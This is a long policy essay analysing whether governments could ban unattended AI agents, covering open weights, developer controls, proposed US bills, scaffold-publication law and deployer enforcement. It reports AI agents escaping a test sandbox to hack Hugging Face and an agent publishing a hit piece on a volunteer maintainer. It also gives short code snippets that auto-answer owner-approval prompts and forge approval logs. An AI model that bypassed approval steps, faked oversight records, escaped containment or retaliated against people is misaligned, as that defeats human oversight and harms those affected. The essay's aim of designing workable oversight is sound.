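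Controls outside a model are harder to remove than those built into it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing models while they run, and finds that retraining a model defeats its built-in controls, while controls on outside platforms can persist. For example, a bank's limit on refunds applies regardless of which model submits the request.

### The dispute over open weights

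In July 2026, technology companies published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counts more than 270 signatories. They include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as OpenClaw, OpenCode, Nous Research and Hugging Face, which supply some of the free scaffolds described earlier.

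The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues against prohibition partly on economic grounds, because open weights let a small business use a capable model without paying the highest prices or depending on one supplier. Its other argument is about security. Defenders need models as good as the attackers', many outside researchers can find flaws that one company would miss, and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The two-week loss of Fable 5, which the letter doesn't mention, is a fair example of that last risk.

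Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement that Anthropic published a few days later. He writes that his company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he agrees with the letter about access and competition. He disagrees about security, doubting that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence took years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

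Others would go further than testing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, who says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responds that his company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. One successful defence doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Testing each model for the dangers in question, as Amodei proposes, seems the better way to find out, provided the tests happen before release, when a bad result can still affect the decision to release.

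Amodei also argues that a ban on American businesses using open weights would do nothing about cyberattacks or bioweapons, because whoever is planning them is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. That is persuasive for those harms, but a ban on unattended agents has a wider target. If the aim is to keep ordinary companies from handing over their refunds, hiring or customer records to software that nobody watches, the ban has to reach legitimate businesses.

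### Do open weights make a ban futile?

Anyone can download a model whose weights are already public and run it out of sight, so a ban on fully autonomous agents built with such models would stop only the people who chose to obey it. No later law can recall Kimi K3 or the small Qwen model, and a ban can't depend on their developers to stop anyone using them.

How much this helps someone evade a ban depends on the size of the model. Take the shop owner from the first example, who saves $6,000 a year by leaving the agent alone and faces a $20,000 fine. A private copy of Kimi K3 on rented servers would cost over $400,000 a year, so no fine is needed to put the owner off. A gaming computer might cost $1,000 a year, spread over its life. If running the agent at home cuts the chance of being caught from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the two sides of the condition are

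0.02 × $20,000 + $1,000 = $1,400 < $6,000

and the owner breaks the law. With the hosted agent the left-hand side was $2,500, so buying a computer makes evasion more attractive, not less. To change the owner's mind without raising the fine, enforcers would need a 25 per cent chance of catching an agent that no developer or host can see. They would have to find it through its effects, such as payments and messages, or through an employee who reports it.

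A counterargument is that most people will use a hosted service because it is cheaper and easier, so a ban that covered developers and hosts would cover most agents. The costs above support this for large models. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. That demand doesn't show that people prefer hosted services, because the weights weren't public yet and nobody could run the model at home.

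The split between hosted and local use is hard to measure. Hosts can count the tokens they serve, but use on private machines goes unreported. Download figures include people who never run the model and miss copies that others pass on. Counting tokens instead of agents would also mislead, since one busy coding agent can use as many tokens as hundreds of shops.

Even a perfect count of agents, made while hosted use is legal, would overstate how many a ban could stop, because some deployers would respond by changing where they run their agents. Suppose that of 1,000 unattended agents, 600 use closed models, 300 use open weights on a host, and 100 run on their owners' machines. Developers and hosts could in principle stop the first 900. If deployers moved a third of those to their own machines, the number would fall to 600, and the deployers who moved would likely include those with the most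 to hide.

A hosted model may also have no one willing to control it. With public weights, a deployer who dislikes one host's rules can look for another host with the same model and fewer rules. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that somebody could offer a stripped frontier model as a service from a permissive country, which would spare customers the cost of servers. The hosts' share of use may also shrink. If Epoch AI's finding about consumer hardware still holds, a job that needs the best closed model today will run on a home computer in about a year.

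## Can a ban be aimed at those who build models and scaffolds?

Only a few companies can train a leading model, and they have offices, bank accounts and a great deal to lose, so a legislature could supervise them far more easily than millions of shops. Scaffold authors are harder to find and easier to replace, and in the United States they can also argue that the Constitution protects what they publish.

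### How a developer could discourage unattended use

A developer can train a model to hand work back, so that it stops and asks the owner before issuing a refund. But the model can't tell who answers. A scaffold author could add three lines to the loop:

```
if reply.asks_owner:
    history.append("Yes, go ahead.")
    continue
```

The model receives the same text the owner would have typed. Nearly the same trick restarts a model that stops too early, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests.

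The developer of a closed model could respond by moving the approval step to its own servers. When the model asked for a refund, the server would hold the request until the owner answered a prompt on their phone with a fingerprint. A script can't easily fake that, but the server would have to identify which requests need approval. A call to a refund tool is easy to spot, but mini-SWE-agent sends only shell commands, and the refund might be inside a program the model wrote ten steps earlier. If every command needed approval, the owner would soon be approving them without reading them.

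Developers also set conditions in their terms of use. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, credit, insurance and medicine. This is a private ban on some unattended agents, but it doesn't cover low-stakes decisions such as refunding $18 for a mug. A government could require every developer to adopt a wider version of this ban and close the accounts of customers who broke it.

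The developer would then have to identify those customers from their requests alone, because the approval step normally runs on the customer's computer. One clue is timing: when a person approves each refund, the result reaches the model after seconds or minutes, and rarely at 3 a.m., whereas without a checkpoint it comes back almost at once. But an owner who knew this could make the scaffold wait about a minute before each refund, which would add only forty minutes to a night with forty refunds.

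Even a good detector would make many mistakes. Suppose a developer has a million business customers, of whom 5 per cent defy the ban. A detector that catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 45,000 violators and 47,500 innocent customers.

A developer might therefore prefer something milder than closing accounts. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguards passed suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that even this caused complaints, because normal requests often triggered it. Masnick also reports that Anthropic's record-keeping scared away some large companies. Anthropic had previously let such companies negotiate a guarantee that it would keep none of their data, but with Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 it insisted on holding data for 30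 days for safety reviews. Without such records, a developer could hardly check later for signs that an agent had run all night.

### Limits on other people's scaffolds

OpenClaw gave developers a commercial reason to restrict outside scaffolds. Anthropic sells access to its models by the token or through flat-rate subscriptions, and an agent that runs all the time can use far more than a flat rate was meant to cover. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside scaffolds that had been using subscriptions by imitating Claude Code, its own scaffold. In April it announced that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar programs, and that people using them would have to pay separately.

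The change made OpenClaw more expensive to use with Anthropic's models but didn't forbid it. A shop that used it lightly might accept paying by the token, and a busier one could switch to another company's model. The rule also didn't depend on whether a human approved the agent's actions. It applied even to an OpenClaw user who confirmed every command, while subscriptions still covered Claude Code, which has a setting that skips permission prompts.

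A government could go further and require developers to serve their models only to scaffolds that an inspector has certified as having an approval step. The server would need a reliable way to recognise certified scaffolds, but it receives only what a scaffold sends, and one scaffold can imitate another, as Anthropic found.

### Shutting a model down

A developer can act much faster when it doesn't have to pick out particular customers. Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, the same day the US government imposed export controls on them. Masnick reports that Amazon had alerted the government after its researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about several security flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

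Anthropic cut off all its customers, not just the foreign nationals covered by the order, because it didn't know which customers were foreign nationals. An order to stop serving unattended agents would create the same problem. A developer that couldn't tell which customers were running such agents would have to guess or shut the model down for everyone.

Anthropic had itself proposed a legal authority of this kind, with fines tied to global revenue. Constantin (2026) described the proposal in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, two days before the shutdown. Masnick objects that the government acted without due process.

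The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the government an explicit procedure for ordering AI companies to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical capacity to carry out such orders. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill applies to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

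The maximum penalty is $20 million a day, so a company at the revenue threshold could lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. The government could also check compliance simply by sending the model a request. In the earlier condition, F and p are therefore both high, so a developer would almost certainly obey.

But the bill is designed for disasters. Its possible triggers include an AI system's attempts to evade shutdown, a loss of control, at least ten deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage. The pottery shop's agent would have to issue more than five million wrong $18 refunds to do that much damage. An order would also stop the model for owners who approve every refund. Stopping it for everyone makes sense when a model is dangerous no matter who uses it, but is far too broad a way to find shops that have removed an approval step.

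Lieu cited an incident that OpenAI had disclosed that week. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a closed environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped and that they downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it needed nobody else's cooperation to stop them. But a kill switch helps only once someone notices a reason to use it, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office.

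The incident may also lead to the first formal cases against developers under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Faisal cites a Bloomberg report of December 4, 2026, that the European Commission could open proceedings that month against OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's own review had found three escapes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but Commission officials believe the exemption ends once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory.

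### Banning the model itself

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar outlined in a summary published on September 3, 2026, would ban any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. It would also ban systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

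The words about modification would stop a developer from avoiding the ban by selling a model that falls just short of the definition and letting customers add the rest. The ban would still apply if the missing part were a scaffold. But Liu and Han found in their experiments that scaffolds add rather little ability. Scaffolds mainly let the model act, and the definition doesn't depend on whether a human approves its actions. The ban would therefore allow a modest model that issues refunds without human approval but prohibit a superhuman model whose owner approved every step.

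Suppose Congress borrowed the phrase for a different law and banned every model that runs unattended "or can easily be modified" to do so. Deleting three lines from a scaffold is an easy modification, so the ban would cover any model that can use tools, however carefully its customers supervise it.

US firearms law uses a similar phrase. It defines a machine gun to include a weapon that can be "readily restored" to automatic fire, as well as parts designed solely to convert a weapon. The word "readily" can distinguish between guns because some are much harder to convert than others, but capable models are all about equally easy to put in a loop, so "easily" would hardly distinguish between them.

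The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23 seems to use a different mechanism. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describe a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability, and neither mentions modification. But the bill also lists six "precursor" characteristics, defined as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them.

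One precursor is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. The last is the most relevant to cheap scaffolds. An OpenClaw agent keeps its own memory file and, if it has a shell, can write itself new skills. On a broad reading, it modifies its own functions even when the model inside it never changes.

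Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, since its sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. The objection is strong because it rests on the sponsors' own description. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Because the bill uses the word "possess", it might apply to someone who had downloaded Kimi K3, which sometimes completed a simulated network attack.

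A separate part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and its approval before deploying a system. Stan reports that "advanced" means trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as

6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

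The small Qwen model that runs on a gaming computer uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. To reach 10²⁵ operations, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 556 trillion tokens, about 15 times the 36 trillion it reported for the previous generation. So the pause would almost certainly not cover a model that could run a shop unattended.

A threshold based on computing power would not affect most small businesses, which fits Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But it would be a poor way to stop unattended agents, because it would exempt the models that are cheapest to run in private.

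Cappelletti reports that the bill has little chance in the present Congress. Some people who favour strict regulation oppose it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a dedicated AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he objects to a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that backs the Kill Switch Act, told Roll Call that it wanted a more measured approach. Britain has a comparable proposal, a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, but Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

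### Can a government forbid people to publish a scaffold?

Since all these proposals leave some capable models available, a legislature might try to restrict scaffolds instead. It could require every published scaffold to include an approval step. But the licences for mini-SWE-agent and OpenClaw let anyone copy, change and redistribute them, so somebody could publish a modified version, or fork, without the step the same day. A full copy of a project usually includes its history, and a fork can continue if the original disappears. OpenClaw has already continued after its creator, Peter Steinberger, left and joined OpenAI in February 2026.

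American courts have considered bans on publishing software before. In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and people needed a licence to post encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued to publish one he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that his source code was speech, and that the licence requirement was therefore an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that he had to get permission before speaking. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling no longer counted as precedent, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide.

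*Junger v. Daley* (2000) set a precedent on regulating code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but needed one to export the same chapter in electronic form. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may still regulate what code does. Such a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

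A publisher lost under that kind of test a year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A federal appeals court in New York agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The order also covered links to other sites that carried the program. Copies were already all over the internet, but the trial judge had not considered that a reason to refuse the order.

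Whether a ban on scaffolds would survive in court would probably depend on how much it covered. The government could say, as in *Corley*, that it cared only about what an unattended agent does. But a rule that banned only scaffolds without an approval step would achieve little, since a reader can delete the step. A rule strict enough to prevent that would have to cover supervised scaffolds as well, and perhaps any tutorial that explained the loop in eleven lines. This broader rule would be more effective, but it would be harder to defend in court because it would restrict a great deal of harmless speech.

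The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's list of prohibited practices or are subject to certain transparency duties. Developers of open-source models are also excused from some documentation duties, except where a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If the EU added unattended agents to its prohibited practices, open-source agents of this kind would lose the exemption. Legislators would still have to decide whether a scaffold published without a model counts as an AI system.

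### The Tornado Cash case

The US government's attempt to suppress Tornado Cash is probably the best available test of state action against freely available code. Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user pays a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraws it to a new address. To withdraw, the user provides a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum network's many computers. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter the main contracts, so they could not switch them off, just as an AI developer cannot recall published weights.

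In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from using it. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. GitHub took down the code and suspended its developers' accounts, the project's main website went offline, and Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev. Use of the service fell sharply. But its smart contracts kept running, and Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, put a copy of the code back on GitHub. The following month the Treasury clarified that Americans could publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored the original.

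Six users challenged the sanctions, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024) a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreign "property", and the court held that the unchangeable contracts weren't property because nobody could own them or exclude anyone from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025. The court was interpreting an old statute and didn't decide whether the First Amendment protects such software, so Congress could still try to write a law that covers programs without an owner.

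Prosecutors have had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. In New York, the case against his colleague Roman Storm relied heavily on Storm's actions beyond writing code, such as helping to run the website that many people used to reach the pools and seeking to profit from the service. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to launder money and to violate sanctions. The next month Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

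These cases suggest that a scaffold author who also runs a paid service for unattended agents could be prosecuted. A volunteer who posts a hundred lines of Python and earns nothing from them would be much harder to prosecute. Later in August 2025, a senior Justice Department official said that merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime. That was a statement of policy, which another administration could change.

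Use fell sharply even though the sanctions never stopped the program, because they removed the easy ways to reach it and many people didn't bother with the hard ones. A legislature might get a similar effect by regulating the default settings of popular scaffolds instead of their publication. A law could require the organisation that maintains a widely used scaffold, such as OpenClaw, to ship it with approval prompts switched on. Many users would probably switch them off, but the prompts would stay on for people who never open the settings, and the rule would restrict far less speech than a ban on publishing.

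### What open weights leave of these powers

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's means of controlling agents on private machines, including terms of use and subscription limits. It doesn't affect the law on scaffolds, since a scaffold author never needed the developer's permission.

Shutdown duties would have to apply before release. A strict duty to be able to shut a model down would stop a covered company from publishing its weights, because the company couldn't switch off other people's copies. If the duty covered only the company's own servers, downloaded copies would keep running. The strict reading could keep the most expensive future American models closed. It would not affect weights that are already public, and Congress would struggle to enforce it against a Chinese developer with no business in the United States.

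The Sanders-Casar bill could in principle apply to copies that people have already downloaded, because it forbids possession as well as development. But the authorities would have to find them. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 fits on a single hard drive, and a copy that isn't running sends no messages and makes no payments.

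## Can a ban be aimed at those who deploy agents?

A copy of a model on a hard drive does nothing until a deployer connects it to a scaffold. The deployer chooses the scaffold and decides whether the agent can issue refunds or only read the inbox, and whether a person must approve its actions. A duty on deployers can therefore distinguish a shop owner who approves every refund from one who lets the agent issue them without approval, which is hard to do with rules for developers. It also avoids much of the constitutional difficulty of restricting scaffolds, because American governments can regulate issuing refunds more freely than publishing code. But there are millions of potential deployers, and most of them run their agents where officials can't see.

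### Duties that deployers already have

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules. It defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Its oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, mainly those for uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, managing workers, grading students, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. Refunding a broken mug isn't on the list, but if the pottery shop's owner also had the agent sort job applications, the duties would generally apply to that part of its work.

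Article 14 requires whoever builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

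Neither article requires a human to approve each step. A shop could arguably comply if the agent ranked applicants overnight and a trained manager could check and reverse the rankings in the morning. The Act comes closest to requiring approval in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police database. With some exceptions, a deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

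These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The maximum fine is the same as for model developers, except that for a small firm it is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover. A shop with a turnover of €200,000 would therefore be fined at most €6,000. The owner in the earlier example saves about that much in a year by not approving the agent's steps, so even if detection were certain, the fine would barely cancel one year's savings.

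California took a different approach with AB 316, in force since January 2026. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer defend a civil lawsuit by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) treats the statute as part of a wider trend towards holding the people and companies behind an agent responsible. If the shop's agent charged a customer $1,800 instead of refunding $18, the owner couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence. The owner could still dispute other points, such as whether the harm was foreseeable, and the statute doesn't help victims who don't know whom to sue.

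Singapore published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access, to require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and to check that the approvals work.

The EU requires effective oversight in certain uses, California makes it harder to escape liability after harm occurs, and Singapore recommends approval for some actions. None of these rules bans unattended operation itself, so the pottery shop's agent could lawfully issue refunds all night under all three.

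### Proposals in Congress

American prosecutors can already charge someone who uses an agent to break into a computer, but they have more trouble when an agent does so without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use the law in its current form for such cases. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagreed, arguing that after several incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do. His argument is stronger against a company that knows its own agents have escaped before than against a shop owner who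 has just installed OpenClaw.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The AI Agent Accountability Act is an attempt to close that gap. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced it by October 1, 2026 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

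According to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, the bill would make deployers, which it calls "operators", liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. If "knowingly" covers only running the agent, prosecutors can prove it from a receipt or a settings file. But according to a Chinese-language summary by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators must know that their agent will recklessly cause the damage, which would bring back much of the present difficulty.

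It is also odd to call an agent reckless, since in criminal law the word usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A court would probably ask whether the operator was reckless. Hawley's own outline would likewise make users answer for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, says that a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked is similarly responsible for what the tiger does, whatever the owner intended.

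Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that their system could hack. Courts might have to decide whether refusal training counts as reasonable in an open-weight model, given how quickly people can remove it. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute both groups, including for attempts and conspiracies, according to 

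The bill also provides for civil liability. The existing hacking law lets victims sue, usually when their losses reach $5,000 in a year, and victims would presumably sue in the same way under the bill.

All of this applies only to hacking. The bill would not cover an unattended agent that sent refunds to the wrong customers or published lies about a competitor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a broader section on deployers' liability for harm to businesses and consumers, but that liability also arises only after someone has been harmed.

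The Stop Rogue AI Act is meant to find agents beforehand. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it in September 2026. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would include a "continuous, machine-readable inventory" of an organisation's agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. An inventory helps when an employee has installed an agent without telling anyone, a common problem inside companies. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

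Programmers usually make a log tamper-evident by chaining its entries together. The software computes a short fingerprint for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint(n) = H(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single character of the input. If the shop owner later changes "refund issued without approval" to "refund approved", the fingerprints of that entry and every later one no longer match. The owner could hide the change by recomputing the whole chain, so somebody outside the shop has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. The method can show that nobody changed an entry after writing it, but it can't detect an entry that was false from the start, such as one where the scaffold wrote "approved" when nobody had approved anything.

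Another House bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act of July 2026, would forbid people to disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI service, or to deploy a stealth bot in a way likely to damage or burden a website. An agent that identified itself honestly could still run unattended under the bill. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, points out that journalists, security researchers and people studying discrimination often have good reasons to use automated tools without announcing them.

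### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used free Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project required a human to be involved in such contributions. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his territory. It later posted an apology.

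It was easy to tell that an agent was involved, because the account said so and its activity suggested it too. In a series of posts beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reported that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack about eight hours in. He thought the agent had most likely acted on its own, though he couldn't rule out that a human had told it to.

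Nobody traced the deployer, who came forward anonymously about a week after the attack and still hasn't been publicly identified. They described the project as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They said they had set up the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, sent it only short replies, and neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. They also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which included the instruction "Don't stand down." After Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, it stopped being active on GitHub.

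The biomedical ethicist Adam Schiavi soon used the case in an opinion piece calling for formal accountability structures for agents, according to *A Johns Hopkins Doctor Wants Accountability Rules for AI Agents*. Suppose a ban on unattended agents had already been in force, and Shambaugh had complained to a regulator the same day. GitHub hosted both the account and the blog, so the regulator could have asked it to suspend them within hours. That would have stopped this agent without identifying anyone, but the deployer could then have copied the agent's text files and opened another account under a new name.

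The regulator would have needed a name to fine the deployer. GitHub's terms make a human responsible for every automated account, but that person only has to supply a valid email address. GitHub could have handed over that address and the network addresses the agent had connected from. Those lead to an email provider and perhaps to a company that rents out servers or hides its customers' locations, and each may require a separate legal request, possibly abroad. The companies supplying the models would have been a better source because they usually have a payment card on file. But the deployer said the agent had switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything it was doing. A regulator would first have had to work out which companies to ask.

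Shambaugh could have tried a civil lawsuit against an unnamed defendant, which in the United States can lead to a subpoena for account records. But judges often want to see a plausible claim before allowing one, and much of the post was opinion. The EU's deployer duties would not have helped, because writing a spiteful blog post isn't a high-risk use and a hobbyist may not count as a deployer.

This is the attribution problem: a regulator can know exactly what an agent did and still have nobody to penalise. It is much smaller for businesses. Amazon could sue Perplexity over its shopping agent because a company with a known address supplied it. Even then a court may have to choose between several parties, because of what *AI agent agency* 

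calls "fragmented layers of control". If the pottery shop's owner had paid a web designer to install the agent and never saw its settings, either of them could plausibly be the one who removed the approval step. A ban could settle this by making the business the agent acts for responsible, and leaving it to recover the money from the designer.

### Checking that a human approves

Once a regulator has found the deployer, it still has to establish whether anyone was watching. The shop's customers and bank see only a refund. A deployer who wants the records to look right can replace the approval step with three lines:

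```
wait(random_seconds(5, 90))
log(reply.action, "approved by the owner")
result = run(reply.action)
```

The log now shows approvals at believable intervals. Requiring a fingerprint scan or a physical security key for each approval would rule out the script, but the deployer could then pay someone to touch the key all day. At three seconds each, that person could approve 400 refunds in twenty minutes.

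The planted errors mentioned earlier are a better test. Suppose an inspector with access to the system slips ten plainly wrong refunds into the shop's queue. An attentive reviewer has a 70 per cent chance of catching each one, and somebody who barely looks has a 20 per cent chance. If passing requires catching at least five, the attentive reviewer fails about 5 per cent of the time and the inattentive one passes about 3 per cent of the time. A script that approves everything always fails because it catches none.

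A second model might pass the inspector's test more easily than a person would. OpenClaw already offers an automatic reviewer for low-risk commands, and a deployer could use a similar one to judge every refund. The ban requires a human to check the refunds, but the test would show only that something had checked them. To be sure it was a human, the inspector would have to watch the reviewer at work or ask the staff.

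Regulators could not inspect every business that might deploy an agent. The United States has more than 30 million small businesses. A thousand inspectors who each made 200 visits a year would reach 200,000 of them, or less than 1 per cent. Most cases would have to begin with a complaint from a customer or an employee, but customers have no reason to complain when an agent gives them the right refund.

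### A large insurer and an anonymous hobbyist

In the earlier condition for compliance, pF + c > b, it helps to split a deployer's chance of being caught into two parts:

p = chance of detection × chance of identification once detected

Suppose an insurer employs 200 people at $60,000 a year each to approve an agent's decisions on claims. Dismissing them all would save $12 million a year, but the company would face a fine of 3 per cent of its $2 billion turnover, or $60 million. Anyone who detected the violation would already know whose agent it was. Suppose also that a hobbyist runs something like the matplotlib agent and would pay $500 a year for the fun of letting it run unsupervised. All these figures are invented.

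| | Insurer | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of breaking the ban (b) | $12 million | $500 |
| Fine (F) | $60 million | $20,000 |
| Chance of detection | 25% | 10% |
| Chance of identification once detected | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of being caught (p) | 25% | 1% |
| Cost of evasion (c) | $1 million | $100 |
| pF + c | $16 million | $300 |
| Outcome | Complies | Runs the agent |

The 25 per cent is plausible for the insurer because 200 dismissed reviewers and the managers who dismissed them would know what had happened, and any one of those reviewers could report it to the regulator in a single email. The hobbyist can keep quiet and has no staff who could report it.

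The insurer has a cheaper option than open defiance, though. It could save $10.8 million by keeping 20 reviewers, giving each of them ten times as many claims and calling the result human oversight. The records would be genuine, since a person did click "yes", and the regulator would have to prove that the clicking meant nothing. If it has a 10 per cent chance of proving that, the expected fine is $6 million, which is less than the insurer saves. To deter this, the regulator would need to raise the chance above 18 per cent. It could do so by planting errors, or it could avoid needing that proof by capping how many decisions one person may approve in an hour. A cap is crude, but an inspector can check it with payroll records and a count of claims.

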